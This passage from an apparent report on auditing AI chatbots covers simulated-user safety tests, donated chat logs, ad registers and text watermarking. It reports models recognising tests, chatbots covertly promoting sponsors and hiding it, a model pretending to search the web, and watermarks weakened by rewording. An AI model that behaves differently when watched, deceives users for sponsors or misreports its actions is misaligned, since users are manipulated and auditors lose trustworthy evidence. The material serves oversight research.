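Concerning behaviour was widespread, was worst with simulated psychosis and mania, and generally grew as conversations went on. Psychologically healthy simulated users who wanted the same things got much safer replies. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour, at 1.02, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 at 3.02. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest. Newer versions were generally safer than older ones, except for Grok.

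Anthropic's models also played the users and did the grading, so the researchers retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9. They take this as confirmation because 1.9 is still the lowest score, but they compared it with scores the other chatbots had received from the original grader. They also found that graders are more lenient towards text from exactly the same model. The ranking is probably right, but the size of Claude's lead is doubtful.

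To check the grader, 27 doctors rated 375 exchanges. Their ratings correlated with the grader's at 0.49 and with one another's at 0.41. So the grader was as reliable as a single doctor, but single doctors are not very reliable on this question. Ten of the doctors named a specialty, and none of them was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist on the research team rated a third of the whole conversations and agreed with the grader more closely. Microsoft paid for the doctors' ratings and employs one of the researchers. Its own chatbot, Copilot, was not among the nine.

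A simulation also allows experiments that can't be run on real people. The researchers took conversations that had gone wrong, replaced the first worrying reply with a safer one, and let both versions continue. The safer version stayed less concerning for the next five replies. An auditor can see from logs that bad replies tend to follow one another, but cannot easily show that one leads to the next.

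The persuasion audit by Poungpeth and colleagues simulated users who behaved more like ordinary people. The researchers turned 40 popular Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge into one-sentence questions. A simulated user asked each question and then followed up in one of 15 styles, such as venting, correcting or arguing. Each of the five models answered once with minimal instructions and once with an instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

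Logical argument, the most common technique overall, was less dominant in conversations about mental health, where the models gave encouragement in 53% of replies, compared with 20% across all topics. The user's style made little difference. When told to persuade, the models used logical argument in 77% of replies instead of 69%, and invited the user to reflect in under 4% instead of about 21%. The drop in invitations to reflect could help an auditor detect a hidden instruction, since a chatbot that suddenly stops asking users what they think may have been given a new one. A restrained instruction like the one in Velez and colleagues' experiment might not change the replies so noticeably.

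The researchers chose their grader by comparing candidates with two people's labels for 53 replies and 65 Reddit comments, a small sample for counting 40 possible techniques. Some techniques must have appeared rarely, if at all, in the 53 replies, so the figures for rare techniques should be trusted less than those for common ones. The human benchmark is also an imperfect comparison because it consists of Reddit's most upvoted comments, which people wrote for an audience and not in a conversation.

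### Where a test differs from the product

An auditor who tests with simulated users can repeat the test later and publish every transcript without exposing anyone's private information. But the results may not apply to real people using the real product.

Simulated people are usually easier to deal with than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote too uniformly and showed too little frustration, which made AI agents look more successful than they were with people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between real and simulated users in all kinds of behaviour in coding and writing, including some habits that only simulated users had. *SimulatorArena* (2025), however,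 concludes that simulators can be an effective, cheap substitute for people in evaluating assistants. These results are compatible if simulators are good enough to rank chatbots but not to measure how often something goes wrong. Excessive cooperation is less of a problem in the mental-health audit because its simulated users were instructed to cause trouble, but for the same reason its scores are a poor measure of how often problems occur.

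Most simulated tests also reach the model through its API rather than the website or app that people use. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested both routes with 56 conversations of 20 turns, in which a simulated user showed signs of delusion or conspiratorial thinking. For the website tests, research assistants pasted the messages into ChatGPT by hand. The older model GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as on the website, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. For GPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the website version behaved slightly worse. The API results reversed completely when the researchers repeated a test two months later, although the model's name had not changed.

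An auditor therefore cannot assume that the API consistently makes chatbots look better, or worse, and correct for it. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chat interface. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API. Adding publicly circulated copies of the products' system prompts and changing the sampling settings did not reliably close the gap, though the copies may have been incomplete or out of date, a problem outside auditors usually face. When auditing a deployer's chatbot, such as a bank's, an auditor should test the one on the website, because a test of the underlying model leaves out the bank's instructions.

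The model may also recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked a GPT-5.2 model to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every kind of traditional test, and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. It recognised most of the tests by their exam-style questions and requests for a particular file. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no case in which a chatbot recognised the audit, but their grader could only detect suspicions that the chatbot expressed.

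Finally, a new test account has no earlier conversations for the chatbot to draw on, so the test misses both the benefits and the dangers of personalisation. Measuring how much this matters requires real conversation histories.

### Conversations that users donate

Users can usually download their own histories, and some will give them to researchers. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) recruited 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a website for paid online tasks. The participants exported everything they had asked ChatGPT, and a program on their own computers removed names and email addresses before they uploaded the rest. The researchers collected 202,590 conversations, 15,555 of them about health.

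A Gemini model graded each health reply from 1 to 7 for safety, and the worst reply set the score for the conversation. In each country, between 21% and 26% of health conversations scored 3 or less, which the researchers call high-risk. Questions about symptoms and existing conditions scored worst. Between 52% and 62% of people who had asked about health had at least one high-risk conversation. Both figures describe the same conversations, so a report that gives only one can make the problem look small or very large.

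The grader then scored many of the conversations again, this time with a summary of what the user had told ChatGPT in earlier chats. About one in four of those that had seemed safe were now rated high-risk. The largest change was in fitness advice, because a workout that suits a healthy adult may injure someone who mentioned surgery a month before. Tests with a fresh account could not have found these risks because the account has no earlier chats.

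The figures rest on a model's judgement. One of the researchers read 128 conversations that the grader had marked as high-risk and could name a specific fault in every one. That suggests few false alarms, although a reader who knows that a conversation has been marked is likely to find something wrong with it. The check did not measure how many dangerous replies the grader missed. The 15,555 conversations came from 754 people, about 21 each, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of conversations from different people would be.

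The larger problem is that people who donate their chats may differ from those who do not. The participants were online workers willing to sell their chat histories, and in India and Pakistan they were mostly young men. Someone who is ashamed of a conversation can delete it first or refuse to take part. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared 237 people who donated their chats from Character.AI, a companion service, with participants who did not. Donors had used the service for longer, disclosed more to it and were more likely to be single. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but they could adjust only for differences they had measured.

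In another comparison, willingness to donate mattered less than recruitment. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found that, among established ChatGPT users, donors and non-donors had nearly the same number of conversations a day (0.252 and 0.259). However, 40% of the eligible donors lived in Britain, compared with 71% of the people in the original survey. Donors and non-donors may also have discussed different things.

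Extreme cases are also valuable because they can record relationships far longer than a ten-turn simulation can reproduce. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm, an average of more than 20,000 per person. Many of them were found through a support group, and the sample cannot be used to estimate how common such harm is. *DelusionEval* (2026) combines chat logs with outside testing. It cuts the transcripts of 18 such users into 677 test histories, so that an auditor can give any model a real conversation in progress and see how it replies.

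### When inside and outside figures disagree

Inside evidence comes from a company's own logs, and outside evidence comes from simulated users or donors. The two will often differ without anyone lying, so the first check is always whether both sides counted the same thing. Suppose a consumer group asks the bank's chatbot about early loan repayment 1,000 times and gets a false answer 9 times, or 0.9%, while the bank reports errors in 0.01% of conversations. If 1% of the bank's customers ask about repayment, both figures can be right, because 0.9% of 1% is about 0.01%.

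It is harder to tell whether newer models are safer. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that they generally were. OpenAI reported from its own traffic that a 2025 update to GPT-5 had cut faulty replies in difficult mental-health conversations by 65%. Yet in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's donated chats, the share of conversations rated high-risk rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 in all four countries, before falling in two of them with GPT-5.2. The donated chats covered health in general, which may explain part of the difference. The scoring may explain more, because each conversation is scored by its worst reply. If each reply has a 2% chance of being high-risk, the chance that a conversation counts as high-risk is 18% with 10 replies and 33% with 20. Newer models could therefore look worse just because people talk to them for longer, though a user who gets more dangerous replies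 is still worse off.

Williams and colleagues' method could settle this. A researcher would take the donated conversations up to a given message, have the old and new models each write the next reply, and use the same grader for both. Any remaining difference would come from the models, not their users. Outsiders with no donors can also use the method, though less accurately. The researchers' estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average when they used 100,000 conversations from the public dataset WildChat, and by a factor of 1.75 when they used recent private chats.

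They also showed how to find out why a forecast differed from the real figure. Before looking at data from GPT-5.4's actual use, they forecast that the model would pretend to search the web while really using its browser as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The real figure was 35.2. To check whether the wrong mix of conversations had caused the error, they ran GPT-5.4 in the same test setting on conversations from its own period of use. The new estimate still mostly did not match the real figure, so the cause was the test setting, which differed from the live product.

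For a regulator, the direction of a disagreement suggests what to check next.

| Disagreement | Possible reasons | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tests look worse than the company's figures | The tests use hard cases, the company's grader has no category for the fault, or its sample leaves conversations out | Run each side's grader on the other's transcripts, then draw similar conversations from the log |
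| The company's figures look worse than outside tests | Real users have long histories, or the tests bypassed the product's instructions | Repeat the tests in the public product, using accounts with a history |
| The same outside test gives a new result a month later | The model or system prompt changed | Ask for the audit trail between the two dates |

If the gap remains after these checks, the regulator should have people read conversations from the log itself, chosen at random from the topic in dispute. Outside testers can also help, because the company's log should contain their test conversations word for word, just as it should contain customers'. If a tester held 1,000 conversations and the company can produce only 940, the regulator knows the log is incomplete before reading any customer's chat.

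## Publishing what a system was told to say: from ad libraries to chatbot registers

An auditor can sample a company's logs or test its chatbot with invented customers, but the chatbot's users may never learn the results. Advertising offers a more public model. In 2018, after Russian groups had bought political ads on social media around the 2016 American election, Facebook, Google and Twitter opened searchable archives of political ads. Anyone can use such an ad library to look up ads, including ones they were never shown.

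### What an ad library records

Article 39 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) now requires very large platforms and search engines to publish a searchable repository of the ads they show, commercial as well as political. Each entry contains the ad itself, the sponsor, whoever paid if that was someone else, the dates it ran, the main targeting criteria and the number of people reached. It stays public until a year after the ad last ran. The service must leave out personal data about the people who saw the ad.

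Regulation 2024/900, the EU's law on political advertising, has applied in most respects since October 2025. Each political ad needs a notice that states the sponsor, the amount paid, the source of the money, the election concerned and any targeting. The largest services must keep the entries in their ad repositories public for seven years. *Mapping Compliance* (Sekwenz and Gsenger, 2025) explains that the regulation also adds a common European repository to the ones platforms run.

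### Missing ads, and platforms that stopped selling them

Some archives have turned out to be far from complete. Facebook relied on advertisers to declare their political ads, and most did. Its own checks were supposed to catch the rest, but a 2022 audit of 33.8 million Facebook ads by Le Pochat and colleagues found that the checks missed 61% more ads than they detected worldwide. In the United States, 55% of the ads the checks detected were not political.

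Article 39 covers all ads, so it avoids the problem of sorting political ads from others. But when Mozilla and the research firm CheckFirst tested the ad repositories of 11 large companies in 2024, they found none that worked fully. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, 120 million euros for several breaches of the DSA, including an ad repository that lacked basic facts such as an ad's topic and who had paid for it. TikTok avoided a fine over its repository by promising, among other things, to show each ad in full as users saw it.

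The rules on political advertising instead led Google and Meta, which owns Facebook, to stop selling political ads in the EU by the time the rules took effect in October 2025. Both companies called them too uncertain to work with. Parties can still publish ordinary posts, which no ad library covers. Bans also don't reliably remove the ads. Sekwenz and Gsenger cite a 2024 test in which TikTok failed to enforce its own ban on political ads. A similar register for chatbots would probably lead some companies to leave the market rather than fill it in.

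### Ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, at first for logged-in American adults on its free plan and a low-cost plan called Go. *Pagsubok ng mga ad sa ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026), the Filipino edition of the announcement, promises that ads are labelled, appear separately from the answer and do not influence it. OpenAI chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and earlier reactions to ads. Advertisers see only totals such as views and clicks.

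By 21 October, ChatGPT ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. At launch, OpenAI kept ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. By August it allowed some health and finance ads and had revised its ad rules four times since March, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026). Anyone who later checks whether an ad broke the rules will therefore need a dated copy of the rules as well as the ad.

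The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI will then have to publish an ad repository under Article 39 (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*), and vetted researchers will be able to request data under Article 40. As of December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to run a public ad archive. Users can see a history of the ads ChatGPT has shown them, but not the ads it has shown others.

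There is some doubt about how far the designation reaches. ChatGPT qualified because 159.1 million people a month use its search function in the EU, and Vermeulen and Lemoine expect argument over how far the duties extend to chats that involve no search. TNW's *ChatGPT Ads hits $1B annualised* notes another gap, which is that the DSA's ban on ads based on profiling with sensitive data, such as health or religion, applies to online platforms, while the Commission put ChatGPT in the search category.

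A separately placed ad should fit an Article 39 repository fairly well because it has a sponsor, a period and a text. According to the Korean news report *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (최, 2026), OpenAI is introducing software that adjusts an ad's wording to the conversation and translates it into the user's language. These two features fit the repository badly because the advertiser's original copy may differ from what a particular user read.

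The other feature is the Sponsored Agent, which OpenAI began testing with selected American advertisers on 16 September. A user who clicks an ad can start a labelled conversation with a chatbot that a business sponsors. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that OpenAI keeps this conversation separate from the original chat and from ChatGPT's own answers. The whole conversation is advertising, and none of its text exists until the user starts typing.

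If OpenAI brings Sponsored Agents to Europe, Article 39 will require it to archive the content of the ad, but the article does not specify whether that means only the invitation or also the conversation that follows. OpenAI could not publish every conversation, because users write part of each one and the article forbids publishing personal data about the audience. For the same reason, a company could not simply upload its generated ads, even if it wanted to.

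### Influence inside an answer

An archive of placed ads also cannot show whether OpenAI keeps its promise that ads don't influence answers, because a sentence that favours a sponsor looks like any other sentence in the reply. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that in some countries ads can already appear inside Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. These ads are still separate units that Google sells through its ordinary ad system.

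Models will favour sponsors if their operators ask. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) summarises an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a gentle instruction led most of 23 leading models to recommend a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how such instructions affect people's choices. In the study, 2,012 frequent readers of e-books each chose one book from a real Kindle catalogue, to receive afterwards. Software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot built on one of five leading models, in one of the five versions below. Afterwards they said whether they had noticed any favouritism and, if so, towards which books. The last column gives the average share of the books they named that were actually sponsored,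 counting anyone who noticed no favouritism as zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

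Random choice would have given 20%. Placement, which an ad library can record, made little difference, and the large effect came from the chatbot's sentences, which an ad library would not contain. The labels and warning reduced that effect by 5.7 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

The stakes were low because participants were choosing a free book, and people may resist more when they spend their own money. Still, participants placed some value on their choice. When the researchers offered a dollar in exchange for the book, those the chatbot had persuaded kept it about as often as everyone else. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5% more of them took the dollar, compared with about 1% more in the search group.

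Individual shoppers rarely noticed the concealed promotion, but an auditor with the list of sponsored books could have found it easily. Among 50 shoppers in that group, about 20 would have chosen a sponsored book, compared with 10 by chance. The comparison is harder in a real shop because sponsored products are not chosen at random, and a popular brand may deserve its recommendations. The auditor would need to know how often the chatbot recommended a product before its maker started paying.

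Outsiders could test OpenAI's promise in a similar way, by asking the same shopping questions on a plan with ads and a plan without. If a brand normally appears in 30% of answers, it takes about 1,400 questions on each plan to reliably detect a rise to 35%. A difference might also come from the plans' different models, so the test is better for raising suspicion than for proving that OpenAI broke its promise.

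### What to publish in place of the ad

A register of chatbots would need substitutes for the missing finished ad. There are four obvious candidates, and each leaves something out.

The most informative record to publish is the instructions given to the model, together with the sponsor's name. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, anyone who read the hidden prompt would have seen the scheme at once. Some providers already publish such text voluntarily. Anthropic has released the system prompts of its Claude apps since August 2024, and xAI began publishing Grok's in May 2025, after Grok's comments about South Africa.

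When Grok posted antisemitic replies in July 2025, outsiders could see that its published prompt had recently gained a line telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI blamed a separate change in the software that fed Grok its input. A published prompt can therefore be genuine and still be only part of what the model received. A prompt also does not determine the reply. *Just Ask for a Table* found that a thirty-token user request was enough to defeat sponsored recommendations in twelve models, with the operator's instructions unchanged.

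Targeting criteria show the public which groups a sponsor tried to reach. They are essential if a campaign tells pensioners one thing and students another. For a chatbot, they understate the tailoring, because much of it happens during the conversation. If a loan company addressed everyone over 18 but its chatbot pressed harder on people who mentioned debts, the register would show no targeting beyond age.

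A sample of real conversations contains the words that people received, so journalists could find false claims in it that don't appear in the instructions. But a random sample small enough to manage will usually miss rare faults, and somebody has to remove the users' personal details. Deleting everything the user wrote is not always enough, because the chatbot's replies may repeat those details, as in "I'm sorry to hear about your divorce." Conversations with simulated users don't raise this privacy problem, so a register could publish them in full and label them as tests.

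Aggregate statistics can show how often a chatbot raised a topic, recommended a sponsor's product or sent people to a particular website. They protect privacy best but, like any privacy-preserving analysis, cover only what somebody chose to measure.

Existing registers of AI systems give only part of the information needed to know what a system was told to say. Helsinki opened a public register in 2020 that includes the city's own chatbots and describes their purpose and data. From December 2027, providers will have to register most high-risk systems under the AI Act, including campaign callers, in an EU database. The provider registers its product once, so the database could show that a calling system exists but not what a particular campaign told it to say.

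### What happens when people read the instructions

Chatbot rules mostly require telling users that they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether also disclosing the chatbot's instructions would help. In late July 2026 they had 1,500 British adults rate a policy from 0 to 100, exchange two to six messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and rate it again. The chatbot used the most effective persuasive prompt from earlier work by Hackenburg and colleagues and presented itself as outreach from a campaign.

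The chatbot was the same for everyone. One group got no notice. Another saw the EU's label for AI-generated content on a card before the chat and on a banner during it. The last group's card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would defend, its method and the order to hide its goal.

| Notice | Average change in support |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
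| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label failed because it told people nothing new. In every group, 98–99% knew afterwards that they had talked to an AI. Reading the instructions halved the effect, with a reduction on all 60 policy topics in the study. People who read them also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign.

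This is good evidence for disclosing instructions, but it has limits. The researchers chose topics on which people had proved easy to persuade, tested a single prompt, and required at least two exchanges, when real voters could have ended the conversation sooner. The effect might also fade once such cards become routine. Because the card disclosed the system's aim, method and concealment together, the experiment can't show which part mattered. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, shoppers warned that the chatbot would promote some products chose sponsored books almost as often as shoppers who weren't warned. Learning that a system was told to hide its purpose may matter more than learning that it has one, though the two experiments also differ in subject and stakes.

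A register would do much less than the card if people had to look it up. If 5% of a campaign's audience read its entry before the conversation, the average effect on the whole audience would fall by only about a third of a point, even if those readers responded as strongly as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants. The instructions therefore have to appear in the conversation, and the register lets others check them. The researchers warn that such a notice depends on what the deployer reports and can mislead, and they argue for making it binding and auditable. They do not propose a register, but one would be a natural way to do that.

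### AI in American campaigns

Campaigns seldom disclose their use of generative AI. For *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) ran detection software on websites, emails and X posts from a set of 12,977 candidates in American elections between 2023 and 2025. The software marked 7.6% of 29,996 texts and 6.1% of 104,562 images as AI-generated. The researchers found one disclosure on the campaign websites, and it did not specify what content it covered. They found none in the 505 posts they checked with images that the software had marked.

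The figure for text is fairly solid, because independent tests of that detector have found few false alarms, but the figure for images is not. The researchers checked their image detector against 340 images that an earlier study had classed, half as AI-generated and half as real. False alarms made up 5.2% of all 340 images, or about one in ten of those classed as real. A detector with that error rate would flag more than 6.1% of a collection containing no AI images. The earlier study's labels came from a model and included errors, so the true false-alarm rate may be lower. Still, some of the 505 posts probably had nothing to disclose.

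Nearly half of American states have laws on AI content in elections, but most of these laws cover only "materially deceptive" material. Overall, candidates in those states did not use measurably less AI than candidates elsewhere. An ordinary AI-written campaign text is legal almost everywhere, with or without a label.

Expense reports showed some of the AI use that the detectors missed. The researchers found 129 candidates, in federal races and four states, who reported paying for AI tools. The most common suppliers were Prompt.io and Calltime AI, and most of the tools were for outreach or logistics, which leave little on a public page. The detectors found no AI content from 48% of the 129. Gueorguieva and colleagues propose requiring campaigns to report AI spending, along with better disclosure by platforms. Spending reports would help identify which campaigns use AI callers, but they would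 miss campaigns that use free tools and would not show what the callers told voters.

### An entry for a campaign's AI caller

The illustrative entry below combines the fields of the EU's ad repositories with the four substitutes for a finished ad. No law prescribes such an entry, and neither Rauchfleisch and Jungherr nor Gueorguieva and colleagues propose one. The candidate, Maria Dunn, and all the figures are invented.

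| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sponsor | Committee to Elect Maria Dunn, state senate |
| Cost | $3,000 to a calling service |
| Period | 12 October to 2 November 2026 |
| Stated purpose | Persuade the listener to vote for Dunn |
| Instructions | Version 1 (to 20 October) and version 2, both in full. Version 2 adds: "If the hospital comes up, explain that our opponent voted to close it." |
| Details added for each voter | First name, town, and one of six likely concerns from a data supplier. The text for each concern is attached |
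| Targeting | Registered voters over 60 in three counties, except members of the opponent's party |
| Reach | 40,000 answered calls |
| Topics | Hospital 30%, taxes 25%, when or where to vote 10% |
| Sample | 300 calls that the election authority drew at random, without the listeners' words, and 50 complete test calls |
| Evidence | Daily hashes of the call log, lodged with the authority |

A reporter who found this entry in October could look up how the opponent had voted on the hospital. The opponent could answer the charge before election day, in the right three counties. Neither would need to find a voter who had recorded a call. The authority could also compare the published instructions with the hashes of the prompts in the campaign's log, and would notice if the caller had been using different instructions.

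The sample could still miss some faults. If the caller gives the wrong voting date in one call in 1,000, 40 people hear it, and the sample of 300 has about a 26% chance of including any of those calls. Drawing the 300 from the roughly 4,000 calls about when or where to vote raises the chance to about 95%, if all the mistakes are among them. The authority should therefore choose the sample after it has seen the topics.

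Checking the sample would take more work than searching an ordinary ad library. Sekwenz and Gsenger already wonder how anyone will meaningfully explore an audio platform's ad repository. Transcripts make calls searchable but lose the voice, which may be the most important part of a call that imitates a politician, so the sample should include some audio of the system's side.

### Objections to a register

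Companies will object that their instructions are trade secrets, and some have a point. A retailer's prompt may contain its profit margins, and a bank's may describe how the software recognises fraud, which would help fraudsters. A register could publish the instructions that shape what people hear, such as goals, claims and topics to avoid, and leave the rest with the regulator. The case for secrecy is weaker for the persuasive parts. Anthropic and xAI publish their prompts and still compete, and advertisers have lived for years with rivals studying their ads in public ad libraries. Companies may also have a less respectable reason to resist, since people who read the instructions in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study thought worse of the campaign.

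A harder problem is that many prompts differ from user to user. This is manageable in the Dunn entry because the software fills a template, and six texts for six concerns are easy to publish. Even 50 combinations would be readable. But a campaign could have another model write a new briefing on each voter, which would produce 40,000 briefings and again leave no fixed text to publish. The register could publish the briefing model's instructions and the types of data it received. This would help, but each added layer of generated text makes it harder for the public to work out what the caller will say, so a sample of calls becomes more important.

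Sponsors could also keep their instructions vague. An entry that reads "Be helpful and talk about Dunn's record" would not reveal the hospital claim, which might come from training or from a document the model looked up. Short prompts are a normal way to run a model, so requiring precise instructions would not work. It is better to hold sponsors to their stated purpose. If a shopping chatbot's entry lists neutral advice as its purpose but its sampled conversations favour one supplier, the entry is false, whatever instructions the prompt contains. Enforcing this would require a penalty for false entries and an outside body with access to the logs.

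Finally, small sponsors would struggle with the paperwork. A candidate for a town council who uses an AI caller to reach 300 households should not need a lawyer, so a register needs a threshold. It is better to base the threshold on people reached than on money spent. The invented calls cost 7.5 cents each, so a $10,000 threshold would exempt a campaign until it had reached more than 133,000 people, and a sponsor with a free tool would never meet it. The threshold might be 1,000 people in a month, counted across everyone who shares a sponsor so that a campaign can't avoid the duty by setting up ten committees.

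Below the threshold, the calling service could automatically submit a short entry with the sponsor's name, the dates and the instructions, all of which it already holds. This resembles Article 39, under which the platform adds the ads of small and large advertisers to the same archive. It also has the same weakness, because a calling service might decide that political customers are not worth the trouble, as Google and Meta did in Europe. A campaign that runs an open model on its own computers has no supplier to file an entry.

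## Tracing a text back to the system that wrote it

Some texts have no register entry, log or receipt showing where they came from. For example, a voter may get a long unsigned message about a hospital closure, or a customer may produce a letter that a bank denies sending. The investigator must then determine from the text alone whether a particular AI system wrote it.

A provider can check whether its system wrote a text by hiding a watermark in everything its models write and testing the text for it, or by storing everything its models write and searching the store. Both methods work only if the provider started using them before its model wrote the text. Software can also judge a text by its style, as the detector that Gueorguieva and colleagues ran on campaign material does, but style is better evidence that some AI wrote a text than that a given system did. OpenAI withdrew its own style-based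 classifier in 2023 because of its "low rate of accuracy", as Information Age reports.

### The green-list method

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues at the University of Maryland published the method that most later work on text watermarks starts from, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). It acts during token sampling, after the model has scored every token in its vocabulary and before the software draws one:

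1. The software computes a hash from a secret key and the previous token.
2. The hash seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green share is called $\gamma$ and is often one half.
3. The software adds a small bonus to the score of every green token.
4. It draws a token in the usual way, then makes new lists for the next position.

If two possible tokens have scores of 2 and 1 and the temperature is 1, the lower-scoring token has a 27% chance of being chosen without the watermark. With a bonus of 2 for green tokens, its score rises to 3 and its chance to 73% if it is green and the other is red. If both tokens are the same colour, their chances don't change. The bonus also has almost no effect when one token scores far higher than the other. With scores of 12 and 1, it raises the weaker token's chance from about 0.002% to 0.01%, so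 the model will still finish a famous title correctly.

Someone who writes without the key picks green tokens about as often as chance predicts. A detector that has the key rebuilds the lists for each position and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the model, the prompt or any log, which makes this much cheaper than replaying a reply. If the text has $T$ tokens and $G$ of them are green, the test score is

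$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

The numerator is the number of green tokens minus the number expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count, which measures how much the count typically varies from the expected number.

Suppose the unsigned message about the hospital has 200 tokens, that $\gamma$ is 0.5, and that 130 tokens are green. The number expected by chance is 100, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7.1, so $z = 30/7.1 \approx 4.2$. A text written without the key would score that high about once in 90,000 times. This is strong evidence for a single message that the investigator already had reason to suspect.

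A score of 4.2 is much weaker evidence if somebody found the message by scanning the internet, because about 11,000 of every billion human-written documents of the same length would score at least that high by luck. (The formula approximates the count with a bell curve, and an exact calculation gives about 13,000.) The next table shows how the figure changes with length if 65% of the tokens are green at every length.

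| Tokens | Green tokens | $z$ | Human-written texts per billion scoring as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26 | 1.9 | 29 million |
| 100 | 65 | 3.0 | 1.35 million |
| 200 | 130 | 4.2 | 11,000 |
| 400 | 260 | 6.0 | 1 |

Raising the detector's threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more watermarked texts. Keeping false alarms to about one in a billion at 200 tokens requires a threshold of 143 green tokens. If watermarked texts of that length average 130 green tokens, the detector would catch only about 3% of them.

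The calculation also assumes that each token is independent evidence, which is untrue of repetitive text. If a letter contains the same disclaimer ten times, the same pairs of tokens recur and get the same colours each time, so a disclaimer that happens to be mostly green would raise the score ten times. A detector can avoid this by counting each distinct pair once. Copying between documents causes a similar problem, because if a widely shared human text scores high by chance, every copy of it is a false alarm.

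### Marks that leave the odds alone

The green list makes the model choose some words it would not otherwise have chosen. Most schemes now in use avoid this by changing only the source of the random numbers. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) traces these schemes to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and describes Claude's mark as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

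Aaronson's idea is close to the replay test of Karvonen and colleagues, except that the random numbers added to the model's scores come from a secret key and the preceding few words instead of a logged seed. Anyone with the key can therefore recompute these numbers from the text alone. The detector doesn't have the model's scores, but it can check whether the tokens in the text tend to have unusually high random numbers.

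SynthID-Text chooses each word through a kind of tournament. Suppose "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely next words. The software draws two candidates from the model's probabilities, and the key gives each word a score of 0 or 1. The higher score wins, and the software breaks ties at random. Half the time, both candidates are the same word and the key has no influence. Averaged over many contexts, "grey" still wins half the time, but in 62.5% of cases the winning word has a score of 1, compared with 50% in text written without the key. The real system runs many rounds with separate scores, so each word provides more evidence.

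When only one word will do, all the candidates are identical and the tournament leaves no trace. Anthropic gives the example of Newton's *Principia*, after which the only right word is "Mathematica". The mark is therefore faint in factual passages, in most computer code, and in human text that Claude has only proofread. It should also weaken as a deployer lowers the temperature, because the model then has fewer real choices. Anthropic warns that six of its older models may not reliably carry the mark if a customer changes the temperature or similar settings. A bank that lowers the temperature to make its chatbot more consistent may also make its replies harder to trace.

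Some critics' objection that any influence on word choice must make the writing worse is fair for a strong green-list bonus, but weak for a scheme that preserves the odds of each word. According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind served watermarked replies to part of its Gemini traffic and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Google DeepMind was testing its own product, but the result matches the mathematical prediction.

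### How often detection works

The most useful public figures come from OpenAI, which announced a text watermark called textGrain in October 2026. Its detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages when set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, but detection falls to 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*).

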